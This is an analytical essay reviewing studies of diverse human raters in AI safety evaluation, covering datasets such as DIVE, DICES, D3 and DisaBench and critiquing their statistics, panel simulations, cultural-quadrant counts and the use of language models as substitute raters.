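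Moral concerns also distinguished people within a country, but the effects were small. Offensiveness ratings were 0.14 higher for each point by which a person's care score exceeded their country's average, and 0.05 higher for each point on purity. By comparison, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region and 0.80 in the Sinosphere, a gap of 0.39. A care score would have to be almost three points above the country's average, on a scale from 1 to 5, to match that gap. In the Sinosphere the link was reversed, perhaps because the pool of raters in China was unusual.

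Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral concerns matter more than a country's average level of concern, since only the individual effects were significant. That may be right, but the estimate for a country's average care score was larger, at 0.27, and with 21 countries to compare, it was too imprecise to be significant (p = 0.087). The 39.5% of variance that comes from individuals includes everything that makes one person's ratings differ from another's, including how strict they are in general, so it shouldn't be credited to moral values alone.

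Asking raters about the subject of the task might explain their differences better than asking about morality in general. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which found that attitudes directly related to the task influenced ratings more than demographics did.

Past ratings are probably the best predictor, judging by how much the ID numbers helped. A developer could give applicants a trial batch and hire those who consistently disagree with the others in the same way. This costs more, because the developer must pay people before choosing them, and it can only reveal differences that the trial items bring out. A rater who is unusually alert to humiliation will look like everyone else if no trial item involves it. A questionnaire could identify her if it included a relevant question.

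These results show how well a trait predicts a score. A trait could do that well simply by identifying strict raters, so the results don't show which criterion brings in the most new values.

### Strictness and selective flagging

The multilevel model adds the same group effect to every item. If the effect for women is 0.2, the model adds 0.2 to a woman's predicted rating whether the image is violent, sexual or insulting. The variance shares in the table therefore measure differences in overall strictness. If a group reacts differently to particular items, most of that difference ends up in the error term.

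One remedy is to add a term for each combination of group and kind of harm:

rating = baseline + group + kind + (group × kind) + rater + item + error.

Suppose one group scores both violent and insulting images 0.5 higher than other raters do. It has a group effect of 0.5 and nothing in the combined term, so it is equally stricter about both kinds. Another group scores violent images the same as everyone else and insulting ones 1 point higher. If the two kinds are equally common, its group effect is also 0.5, but the combined term shows that its members are stricter only about insulting images. This works only for kinds of harm that the researchers have labelled. If nobody has marked which images humiliate someone, a group's sensitivity to humiliation remains in the error term.

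Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, found a way round this for the DIVE ratings. They check whether a group gives its higher scores to worse images, as judged by people outside the group. These are either policy raters, who called each image safe or unsafe, or the rest of the crowd. For each score s from 0 to 4, Mishra and colleagues calculate

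precision(s) = P(outsiders judge the image unsafe | the group's score is s).

Suppose one group scores images from 0 to 4, and outsiders judge 10%, 20%, 35%, 55% and 80% of the images at each successive score to be unsafe. Each step up the scale then reflects a real increase in severity by the outsiders' standard. For a second group, the figures are 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 80%. This group's scores separate the worst images from the harmless ones, but its scores of 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable. Mishra and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. Monotonic precision area rewards each rise in precision and penalises each fall, while weighted recall area reflects how well the scores separate safe images from unsafe ones overall.

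Like rank correlation, the first measure depends little on how strict a rater is. Strictness still has some effect because the measure also gives higher scores to raters who use the whole scale. A rater too strict ever to give a 0 will score lower, however sensibly they order the images.

The results depend on whose ratings are used as the standard. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters have the lowest scores for ordering when compared with policy raters, although they separate safe from unsafe about as well as other groups do. Groups of Black raters do worst on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but on neither when compared with policy raters.

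This makes it less likely that careless rating explains why Black raters in DIVE rank the images differently from most other groups, since careless ratings should match any standard poorly. The better explanation is that many Black raters see different images as serious, and that their judgments partly match the written policy. *Whose View of Safety?* likewise reports that Black raters were closer to policy-based judgments on bias, but both analyses use the same ratings, so they count as one piece of evidence. Mishra and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups. If so, adding Black raters to an untrained crowd may widen coverage more than adding them to a team of policy raters.

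Mishra and colleagues also analysed 107,620 comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected with toxicity ratings in 2021. Kumar and colleagues had already found that religious raters tended to give higher scores. Groups for whom religion is important also order the comments less like the crowd does, so they seem to differ in more than strictness. Raters aged 18 to 24 come closest to the crowd's judgment. The comments came from websites where that age group is most active, so the youngest raters may have understood the slang better. A group can therefore order items differently because it misunderstands them, even if its values are the same.

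Mishra and colleagues propose that anyone collecting ratings choose the most responsive raters from every group. They warn against using the measure of responsiveness to exclude a group, and the same caution should apply to individuals. If most raters overlook humiliation, a rater who scores images by how humiliating they are will look unresponsive to severity, and a developer who follows the measure too closely will drop her.

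### Language models as substitute raters

Developers who can't recruit a group might ask a language model to answer for it. *Whose View of Safety?* tested this with a small language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The researchers asked it to score the DIVE images, first with no mention of who was judging and then from a specific viewpoint, such as that of a Black woman in Gen Z. The average rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.024 to 0.23. Adding examples of ratings to the prompt made no further difference.

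A correlation of 0.23 is low, and it isn't clear that the demographic details produced the gain. As printed, both prompts use a scale from 0 to 4, but only the demographic one defines 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe. The gain was also similar for every group, as it would be if it came only from defining the scale. A fairer test would define the scale in both prompts and check whether ratings made from a young Black woman's viewpoint match young Black women's ratings better than older White men's.

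Saakyan and colleagues set models a different, text-only task. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether people there lean traditional or secular, and whether they put more weight on survival or on self-expression. Models had to predict whether most raters in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. The researchers trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on human ratings and prompted two small reasoning models, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On CREHate and the larger part of DICES, all four beat a baseline that always answers "unsafe". They did not consistently beat it on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. Saakyan and colleagues advise against replacing human raters with such models.

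Larger models do better at a related task, but still not well. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets of surveys and experiments. Their score compares the model's error with that of a guess that gives every answer the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / guess's error).

If 80% of people said yes and 20% no, an even 50/50 guess is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 70% yes is off by 10 and scores 67. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models did worse than the even guess.

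Hu and colleagues compared models' predictions for the general population with their predictions for particular groups, using the questions on which groups differ most. All five of the leading model versions they tested did worse on the groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2 points). Training models to follow instructions improved predictions where people mostly agree but made them worse where opinion is most divided, which is where a developer would most want a varied panel.

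These were mainly opinion surveys rather than safety ratings, and the five versions date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may well do better. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

Models look more useful for deciding which items people should see. Saakyan and colleagues trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to pick out culturally sensitive items in D3, those that probably only one of the four quadrants would call unsafe. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of picked items that are really sensitive) and recall (the share of sensitive items picked). Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. But half the test items were sensitive, so a model that always answered "sensitive" would score 0.67. Only Gemma's advantage over that baseline was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.044).

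In practice sensitive items are rarer than in the test, at about 11% of D3. Suppose the 0.72 came from a recall of 75% and a precision of 69%, and that the model mistakes other items for sensitive ones as often as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 items, it would send about 380 to people, including 83 of the 110 sensitive ones. This would save a good deal of human work but miss about a quarter of the sensitive items. To train the model, the developer would still need ratings of similar items from people in several quadrants.

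## How many more harmful outputs a diverse panel catches

Groups of raters can give different scores without changing any verdict. If South Asian raters scored every image a little higher than everyone else, but no image was near the threshold for flagging, a panel with South Asian raters and one without them would flag the same images. To find out how many more harmful outputs a diverse panel catches, researchers have to count the items on which the verdict changes.

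### Simulated panels of five

Most evaluations collect only three to five ratings per item, so *Whose View of Safety?* simulates small panels using the much larger set of ratings in DIVE. The procedure for South Asian raters is as follows.

1. Put the ratings by South Asian raters in one pool and all other ratings in another.
2. For each of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs, draw five ratings at random from each pool and average each set of five.
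3. Compare both averages with a threshold. If only the South Asian average is above it, note the pair.
4. Do this 100 times and keep the pairs noted in at least half of the runs.

The last step removes pairs on which the two panels disagree only in a few unusual draws.

Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that everyone else passed. White raters passed 17 bias pairs that everyone else flagged. Gen Z raters flagged more bias than older raters did, but age made little difference for violent and explicit images. Women flagged 9 to 14 more pairs than men in each of the three kinds of harm. They also flagged most of the pairs that men flagged, which is consistent with women mainly having a lower threshold.

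The ethnic differences are less uniform. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and explicit pairs that everyone else passed, so they seem stricter in general. Black raters did the same for violent pairs. Latinx raters stood out only on bias. They may be more selective, or they may be only slightly stricter overall, because raters disagreed most about bias and slight strictness changes more verdicts where opinion is already divided. The Latinx result also depends on which score the researchers used, because Latinx raters' scores for harm to themselves and harm to others differ more than any other group's. The researchers don't specify the score in their description of the simulation.

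A more serious problem is that each pair has only about 32 ratings. About six come from any one ethnic group, and there are only six ways to choose five people out of six, so most of the 100 runs repeat earlier panels. Suppose six South Asian raters give an image scores of 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 1.5. (*Whose View of Safety?* does not give the real threshold.) Every possible panel of five averages at least 1.6, so the group flags the image in all 100 runs. If the rater who gave the 4 had been replaced by one who gave a 1, only half of the possible panels would average more than 1.5. The image would then drop off the list unless the other pool passed it in nearly every run.

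So one person's absence could decide whether an image counts as something only South Asian raters notice. Repeating the draw is more useful for the other pool, where about 26 ratings allow 65,780 different panels, and for men and women, with about 16 ratings per pair from each group. A better check for ethnic groups would be to assign the ethnic labels to raters at random and rerun the simulation. If random groups of the same size also flagged about 20 bias pairs that everyone else passed, the figures of 24 to 28 would mean very little. *Whose View of Safety?* reports no such baseline for the simulation.

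The panel that catches the extra images is the less diverse one. Its five raters are all South Asian, while the five who miss the images come from the four other ethnic groups. The simulation therefore estimates how many images an evaluation could miss by leaving a group out. It doesn't show that a mixed panel would catch them, because one South Asian rater among five contributes only a fifth of the average score. If she gives an image a 3 and the other four average 1, the result is 1.4, still below a threshold of 1.5.

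### Policy raters and automated filters

*Whose View of Safety?* also compares the whole DIVE panel with three existing checks: the majority vote of the policy raters, and LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, two AI models that classify images as safe or unsafe. The policy raters flagged 24% of the pairs, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. The three checks agreed far more often that an image was safe than that it was unsafe, especially for bias.

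| Kind of harm | Pairs | All three checks say safe | All three say unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violence | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

To get one verdict from the DIVE panel, the researchers took the higher of each rater's two scores, for harm to oneself and harm to others, and then the most common of these across all raters. On average about 15 of the 32 raters gave the most common score. If it reached a chosen threshold, the pair counted as unsafe. The researchers tried several thresholds and calculated how often each check missed what the panel had flagged:

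miss rate = pairs the panel flagged and the check passed / all pairs the panel flagged.

All three checks missed a large share of the biased images. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed a smaller share of the explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on the explicit ones. The researchers conclude that existing evaluations may miss harms that varied raters are better at catching. That is plausible for bias. One of the prompts in DIVE is "a group of typical scientists", and if the resulting image showed only White men, someone looking only for blood or nudity would not flag it.

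However, the formula treats the panel's verdict as correct, so if the panel flags a harmless image, passing that image counts as a miss. The policy raters were also at a disadvantage because DIVE's designers deliberately chose many images that most policy raters had passed. The designers didn't use LlavaGuard or ShieldGemma to make that choice, so those filters' misses are somewhat better evidence of a gap. But a gap in a filter may have nothing to do with who rated its training data. ShieldGemma flagged an image if the image scored above 0.5 for any of the policies considered, so it could easily miss a harm that none of those policies covered.

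The panel and the policy raters differed in much more than diversity. Five trained policy raters applied written rules to each image, while about 32 untrained panel members gave their own opinion and guessed at other people's, and the higher of the two scores counted. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so, as *Whose View of Safety?* acknowledges, the effect of policy training can't be separated from that of background. A panel of 32 White men answering the same two questions might have flagged many of the same images.

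In their earlier analysis of the same ratings, Rastogi and colleagues report "25% images" that most policy raters passed but the diverse panel judged unsafe. They do not specify what this is a percentage of. The policy raters passed about 760 of the 1,000 images. If the figure is a share of all 1,000, the panel flagged about 250 of those 760, or a third. If it is a share of the 760, the panel flagged about 190. They also do not give the score at which they counted the panel's verdict as unsafe, and a different threshold would change the figure under either reading.

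The panel also passed images that the policy raters had flagged, most often for violence. Rastogi and colleagues found that many of the violent images the policy raters considered unsafe got a panel score of zero. One reason may be that everyone on the panel had agreed beforehand to look at harmful content. Replacing the policy raters with the DIVE panel would have missed some violent images but caught many biased ones that the policy raters had missed.

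Even when all five policy raters agreed, some groups in the panel disagreed with them. Gen X South Asian women gave fairly high harm scores to many images that every policy rater had passed, while Gen Z White men mostly gave low ones. When every policy rater had flagged an image, Gen Z Black women tended to agree and Gen Z East Asian men gave lower scores. Rastogi and colleagues present these groups as illustrations. With 30 groups of only about 21 people each, a few would look extreme even if background made no difference.

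### Items that only one cultural quadrant flags

Saakyan and colleagues looked for verdicts that differed between cultures rather than ethnic groups. They sorted cultures into four quadrants, by traditional or secular values and by survival or self-expression values, and counted the culturally sensitive items, which exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe. A panel with no one from that quadrant would pass the item.

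They first classified every rating as safe or unsafe. On most scales, any score above the lowest counted as unsafe, including a 1 out of 4 in DIVE. They used a quadrant's ratings of an item only if there were at least three and, where the data allowed, the raters weren't all of one gender, age group or ethnicity.

Three ratings say little about a whole quadrant, so the next step allows for uncertainty. Let θ be the share of people in a quadrant who would call the item unsafe. If k of the n raters flagged it, and every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, then the probability that most people in the quadrant would flag it is

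H = P(θ > ½), where θ follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution.

This equals the chance of getting at most k heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes it easy to check by hand. The sensitivity score for quadrant q multiplies its H by the probability that each other quadrant would pass the item:

S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

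One example is an angry comment about how long the Roman Catholic Church is taking to change. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries flagged it, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. For the five, the probability that their quadrant would flag the comment is H = 1 − (½)⁶ = 0.984. For the eight, H = (½)⁹ = 0.002, so the probability that their quadrant would pass it is 0.998. The score is 0.984 × 0.998 = 0.98.

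Another comment wished Uganda well in its fight against "violent homosexuality". It was flagged by 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries and 1 of 5 from secular countries that emphasise survival. The score is 0.962 × 0.891 = 0.86.

The share of sensitive items was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in the larger part of DICES, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3. It was 3.0% in the study of harmful topics, which had only 66 items. NLPositionality had just nine usable items, one of them sensitive. Saakyan and colleagues summarise these shares as roughly 10%.

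Their conclusion describes the figure as the share of unsafe items that a panel could miss, but they calculated it as a share of all items with usable ratings from at least two quadrants. The figure also adds together the items missed when each quadrant is left out in turn. In D3, a panel would miss 289 of 4,453 items (6.5%) without the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant, but 12 (0.3%) without the secular, survival-oriented one. However, the count excludes every item that two quadrants would flag and two would pass, and a panel from a single country could miss those too.

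### How many of these items chance could produce

The Catholic Church comment is a clear case, but an item can qualify on much weaker evidence. Suppose two of three raters in one quadrant flag an item, and three of ten in another. H is 0.688 for the three raters and 0.113 for the ten, so the score is 0.688 × 0.887 = 0.61 and the item qualifies. If only one of the three had flagged it, the score would be 0.28 and the item wouldn't qualify.

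The average share of such cases across the six datasets falls from 10.5% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 8.0% at 0.6, 3.4% at 0.7 and 1.4% at 0.8. Part of the fall between 0.6 and 0.7 comes from quadrants with only three raters. Two flags out of three give an H of 0.688, so those items cannot reach 0.7, however firmly the other quadrants disagree.

Saakyan and colleagues vary the cut-offs in an appendix, but they don't test how many items would count as sensitive if the quadrants had identical views. For a rough estimate, suppose three raters from one quadrant and ten from another judge every item, and all 13 are equally likely to flag it. Any item that counts as sensitive would then do so by chance.

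| Each rater's chance of flagging | Sensitive at a cut-off of 0.5 | Sensitive at a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 21.0% | 3.6% |

If each rater has a 20% chance of flagging an item, luck alone produces nearly the headline figure. Luck matters much less with larger groups. With 25 raters in each of two quadrants and the same 20% chance, fewer than one item in a thousand would count by luck.

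The larger part of DICES comes closest to that, with about 50 ratings per conversation split between the United States and India. It also has the largest share of sensitive items at a cut-off of 0.7 (7.5%), so it is the best evidence that some of these splits are real. DIVE is the least convincing case. It has the highest share at 0.5, but cultural zone explained nothing in DIVE beyond what age, gender and ethnicity already explained. Chance and ordinary demographic differences could account for much of its total.

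Researchers could test this by shuffling the quadrant labels among the raters, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with demographic profiles, and recounting the sensitive items. Only the amount by which the original count exceeds the shuffled count would be evidence of a cultural difference.

A real difference between quadrants could still be a difference in strictness. The labels that Saakyan and colleagues used to train and test language models show how often most of a quadrant's raters called an item unsafe. The totals for each dataset can be compared with the number of items that only that quadrant flagged.

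| Dataset | Quadrant | Items most of its raters called unsafe | Items only it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Secular, self-expression | 48% | 126 |
| D3 | Secular, survival | 37% | 12 |
| D3 | Traditional, survival | 60% | 289 |
| D3 | Traditional, self-expression | 51% | 58 |
| CREHate | Secular, self-expression | 45% | 33 |
| CREHate | Secular, survival | 50% | 92 |
| CREHate | Traditional, self-expression | 42% | 49 |
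| DICES (larger part) | Secular, self-expression | 13% | 23 |
| DICES (larger part) | Traditional, survival | 23% | 107 |

In all three datasets, the quadrant that calls the most items unsafe also flags the most items that nobody else flags. General strictness would produce this pattern. But it can't explain the 23 DICES conversations that only the American raters flagged, because they were more lenient than the Indian raters. Those conversations reflect either chance or a concern that the Indian raters didn't share.

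### Whether the extra flags are right

Most of these counts treat an extra flag as a harm caught, but a flag can be mistaken or unreasonable. A developer that accepted every quadrant's objections would make its system avoid both the attack on gay people in Uganda and the criticism of the Catholic Church. Many people would welcome one of those decisions and object to the other. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with whichever group flags an item could lead to censorship and make systems refuse harmless requests.

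Raters can also overestimate harm while trying to be considerate. Rastogi and colleagues found that White women in DIVE often justified their scores by the effect an image might have on other people, and suggest that this may lead them to exaggerate the harm. Thinking about others might equally help raters notice harms they would otherwise overlook. To find out which, researchers would need a judgment independent of the panel's, perhaps from people the image depicts.

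The gains would be smaller in ordinary use, because DIVE was weighted towards images that earlier judges had disputed. Suppose 2% of an image generator's everyday output is as contestable as DIVE's bias pairs, and one group alone would flag 6% of those. That group would add 12 flags for every 10,000 images, or 0.12% rather than 6%. A service that generates millions of images a day would still show many people something offensive.

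### Comparison with a stricter uniform panel

A developer that wants more flags can lower the threshold for its existing raters, which is cheaper than recruiting varied ones. In DIVE, White raters' average score for harm to themselves is 0.43 below Black raters'. If this difference were entirely a constant gap in strictness, lowering the threshold for White raters by 0.43 would make both groups flag the same images, apart from chance. A fair test of diversity therefore has to compare a mixed panel with a uniform panel that flags the same number of images.

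Suppose a mixed panel of five flags 200 images out of 1,000. A uniform panel with the same threshold flags 150, including 140 of those 200, so the mixed panel flags 60 images that the uniform panel does not. The researchers then lower the uniform panel's threshold until it also flags 200. If both panels now flag 170 of the same images, the mixed panel alone flags only 30, and lowering the threshold has removed half of the mixed panel's apparent advantage.

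Some of the remaining 30 will be due to chance, since any two panels of five differ. To estimate how many, the researchers would draw two separate uniform panels from the same group and have each flag 200 images. If each panel typically flagged 25 images that the other didn't, diversity would account for only about five of the mixed panel's 30. If each flagged 10, it would account for about 20. Independent judges could then review the images that only the mixed panel or only the uniform panel flagged, without knowing which panel had flagged them. If they upheld 24 of the mixed panel's 30 but only 12 of the uniform panel's, the mixed panel would have caught 12 more harmful images with the same number of flags.

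Another way to make the comparison fair is to match the raters instead of the thresholds. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of personalised content moderation, estimates each rater's strictness with a model that in its usual form is

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

Here θ is the severity of the comment, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on the question, α is the rater's leniency (negative for strict raters), and τ_k marks the step from one score to the next. If θ and δ are 0 and τ_k is 0.5, a rater of average leniency (α = 0) choosing between the two scores picks the higher one 38% of the time, and a strict rater with an α of −1 picks it 62% of the time.

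The study used these estimates to choose raters from five levels of strictness, and varied their demographics only as a secondary aim. A test of diversity could instead use the estimates to give the mixed and uniform panels the same average α. Any difference beyond chance in what the panels flagged would then be hard to attribute to overall strictness. But the estimates need many ratings per person to be reliable, and the raters chosen for this study had supplied only 10 to 25 each.

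The smaller part of DICES already has ratings suitable for comparing uniform and mixed panels, because all 104 raters judged all 350 conversations. Its 25 White raters could form five separate all-White panels of five, and each mixed panel could have one White, one Black, one Latine, one Asian and one multiracial rater. DIVE has only about six White raters per image, enough for two separate panels of three.

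## How the form, the categories and the examples limit what raters report

One panel may catch 12 more harmful images than another without noticing any new kind of harm. Wang and colleagues analysed all 5,372 written comments in DIVE, which give some of the raters' reasons.

### What raters wrote in the comment box

After giving the two harm scores on DIVE's form, raters were asked why the image might be harmful. They could choose violent or graphic content, sexually explicit content, or stereotypes and hateful or inaccurate portrayals of a group. They could also choose "other harmful content" or a conflict with other values, and were asked to explain either choice in writing. The remaining options were for images that they found harmless or didn't understand. Raters could add any other comments in a final box.

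Many raters used the box to describe feelings. Wang and colleagues counted 233 mentions of fear, 62 of sadness and 13 of disgust, as well as 168 comments expressing confusion. Nearly half the mentions of fear were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images the raters had called harmless. An image can frighten someone who doesn't consider it harmful, and a form with questions only about harm doesn't record that fear.

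Raters also disagreed about whether the misshapen faces and misplaced limbs that image generators sometimes produce are harmful. Developers usually treat these distortions as a problem of quality rather than safety. One rater wrote that a man's face was slightly distorted but the image was harmless, while another took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Raters compared images with their prompts too, although they were instructed to focus on the image. Some noted that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture, and others treated a picture that didn't match its prompt as part of the harm.

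It is hard to tell how much of this is new. Fear appears in roughly 4% of the comments and confusion in 3%, and a rater frightened by a gun pointed at a child could have chosen "violent". Distortion and mismatch are more likely to be missing value dimensions because the form had no option for either, but Wang and colleagues don't count how often raters mentioned them.

They counted moral language in the comments with a classifier built on the language model GPT-4o. The classifier found at least one of the six moral concerns from Davani and colleagues' questionnaire in 24.4% of the comments, compared with 7.0% of the prompts. Comments about care, equality or purity tended to come with higher harm scores, but these concerns correspond fairly well to the form's options for violence, stereotypes and sexual content respectively. For example, one comment on a picture for the prompt "Signs of an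 early pregnancy" mentioned nudity and the favouring of one ethnicity. The classifier recorded these as purity and equality, and the form had an option for each. Moral language in the comments is therefore evidence that raters had moral reasons for their scores, but not that the form left those reasons out.

The figure of 24.4% is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues tried the classifier on 5,000 Reddit posts that people had already labelled, its recall ranged from 0.19 to 0.42 and its precision from 0.31 to 0.75, depending on the moral concern. The raters had found purity in 456 posts. With a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.31, the classifier would have marked about 294 posts, about 91 of them correctly. By the same calculation, it undercounted all six concerns, so the true share in DIVE may be above 24.4%. But short remarks about pictures are quite unlike Reddit posts, and nobody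 has checked the classifier on them.

### When raters notice a harm and don't report it

One harm in an image can draw attention away from another. Wang and colleagues report that nudity sometimes seemed to outweigh stereotypes or violence in raters' comments, perhaps because nudity is easier to identify. They give no count, and raters reported both sexual content and stereotypes in one of their examples, a picture of a secretary sitting on a table. Raters chose "sexual" 19 times, "stereotype" 18 times, "not harmful" four times and "violent" once. These 42 choices came from about 32 people, so about ten may have given more than one reason. Wang and colleagues suggest asking for a primary and a secondary harm, which would encourage raters to look again after finding the first.

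Missing comments are a bigger problem. Only 16.8% of ratings came with a comment, and 213 of the 637 raters never wrote one. Another 90 raters wrote more than 20 each, at least 1,890 in all and over a third of the total, so the themes reflect the concerns of raters who commented often more than those of the whole panel. The demographic groups differ much less, with averages ranging from 8.0 comments per East Asian rater to 9.4 per Black rater.

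The "other" option could have brought in new values, but raters commented on only about 13% of the judgments that used it, compared with 20% to 23% for the three named harms. In most cases, the researchers learned only that the rater thought something else was wrong.

A value's absence from the comments is weak evidence that nobody noticed it, especially if few raters would notice it. If a rater who notices humiliation in an image has a 16.8% chance of writing about it, the chance that at least one rater mentions it is 60% when five notice it (1 − 0.832⁵) and 17% when only one does. Wang and colleagues also looked for themes first in the images with the most comments, which makes a value's absence even weaker evidence.

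### Values that no example brings out

Raters can't object to something that no item shows. This limit is easier to measure when raters choose the best of several answers, because researchers can compare those answers with the ones people would prefer.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, made this comparison with 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, participants chose among four answers. One was the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3, and the researchers selected the other three, one balanced and two expressing opposite values. For most prompts, these values came from the two dimensions by which Saakyan and colleagues sorted cultures, traditional against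 secular and survival against self-expression. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score was the average of their choices. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales.

In every country, people's scores centred on the middle but spread in all directions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores.

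Some of the human spread is probably noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 would have concerned these two dimensions, or seven each if evenly divided. If people picked at random among the three selected answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.15 (√(1/6) / √7), so quite a few would seem to have a preference. The models' scores vary less by chance because they average over all the prompts, and chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

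For an evaluation, what matters is whether a rater ever sees an answer that reflects her values. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers independently from the same model, an average of only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one reflecting survival values. Suppose each answer has the same chance p of being traditional. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15,

so p is about 4%, and a rater would need to see 23 answers to have a 60% chance of finding a traditional one. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, didn't reliably help. A model can phrase the same advice in many ways without changing the values behind it.

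Recruiting a religious rater makes little difference if a grieving user asks for comfort and all four answers are secular. The rater will choose the answer she dislikes least, and the dataset will record it as her preference.

Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the request named neither value.

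The researchers also tested whether a model could learn different values from these answers. They took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset, and prepared three sets of answers: the original ones from 21 models, independent answers from one model, and negatively correlated answers from that same model, which was asked for variety. GPT-4o picked the answer closest to a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With the answers from 21 models or the independent answers from one, the trained models showed the value more than the untrained ones only about half the time, as would be expected if training had no effect. With the negatively correlated answers, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

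In this second experiment, GPT-4o rather than people picked the training answers, and it also graded the results. The experiment therefore compares sets of answers and doesn't test what a varied panel would do with them. The remedy also depends on which differences the model associates with diversity. Even with the new method, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer, although tradition is one of the best-studied values. If the model doesn't associate diversity with different views of dignity, asking for diverse answers won't produce those views.

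Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters. Raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, a much higher rate than in DIVE. They were paid by the hour, and people checked the quality of their explanations. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the higher rate suggests that better task design could reduce how often raters leave DIVE's comment box blank.

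### Categories that disabled people helped write

Adding items doesn't help if the form still has no way to record the harm they show. For DisaBench, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft developed new categories with disabled people before anyone labelled the data. They began with red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail) and five one-hour online workshops for more than 100 disabled people. Participants came through a network for disabled employees, so people whose disability keeps them out of work were probably missing.

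The researchers collected examples of failures and then sorted them into categories, over five working sessions. They kept a category only if models really produced the harm and the disabled contributors considered it meaningful. The final list has 12 categories in five groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physical harm; loss of social or economic opportunities; advice to hide one's disability |
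| Representational harms | Dehumanisation; stereotyping and mocking; erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters); worse answers for users who mention a disability; pity and glorification |
| Behaviour reinforcement | Encouraging harmful patterns related to neurodiversity and learning; the same for mental health |
| Denial of human rights | Excluding people from rights or services |
| Digital strain | Overloading users with long or inconsistently formatted text |

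Many of the answers that cause these harms would look good to an outsider. Suppose a user with agoraphobia asks a chatbot to list everything that could go wrong outside the house, and it gives a thorough list. The answer is polite, accurate and what the user asked for, but it makes the fear worse. A rater looking for threats, slurs or illegal instructions would not flag it.

DisaBench contains 175 prompts, of which 94 are meant to provoke a harmful answer and 81 are ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues gave them all to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 and collected 525 responses. Two raters from a team of four people with experience of disability judged each response. They agreed on 382 and called 17.5% of those harmful. Even the ordinary questions led to harmful responses 13.9% of the time.

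OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the responses that the raters had found harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Both caught only stereotyping, but neither was designed to find pity or bad advice about disability.

### Why raters disagreed about pity and erasure

Agreement between the raters was low, with an average κ of 0.31. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues argue that disabled people disagree about pity and erasure, since raters following the same instructions did agree about more obvious harms. That is plausible, but the instructions could have been clear about physical harms, such as burns from a hot pan, and vague about pity.

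The figures are also imprecise. Raters judged only 33 responses to the 11 prompts about pity, which implies a standard error of about 0.2, so the κ for pity can't be reliably distinguished from the overall average.

The two raters must have agreed on at least two-thirds of the responses about pity, even though κ was only 0.09. The most disputed categories were denial of rights and advice to hide a disability, and the raters disagreed on 33% of the responses in each. For κ to be so low with this much agreement, one label must have been very common. Presumably the raters agreed that most of the responses about pity were harmless but rarely picked the same few as pitying.

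Erasure is a clearer case of a shared concern that is hard to apply. The four raters scored the erasure prompts among the highest, at an average of 4.55 out of 5. They evidently took the subject seriously, but they often disagreed about whether a particular response had wrongly ignored someone's disability.

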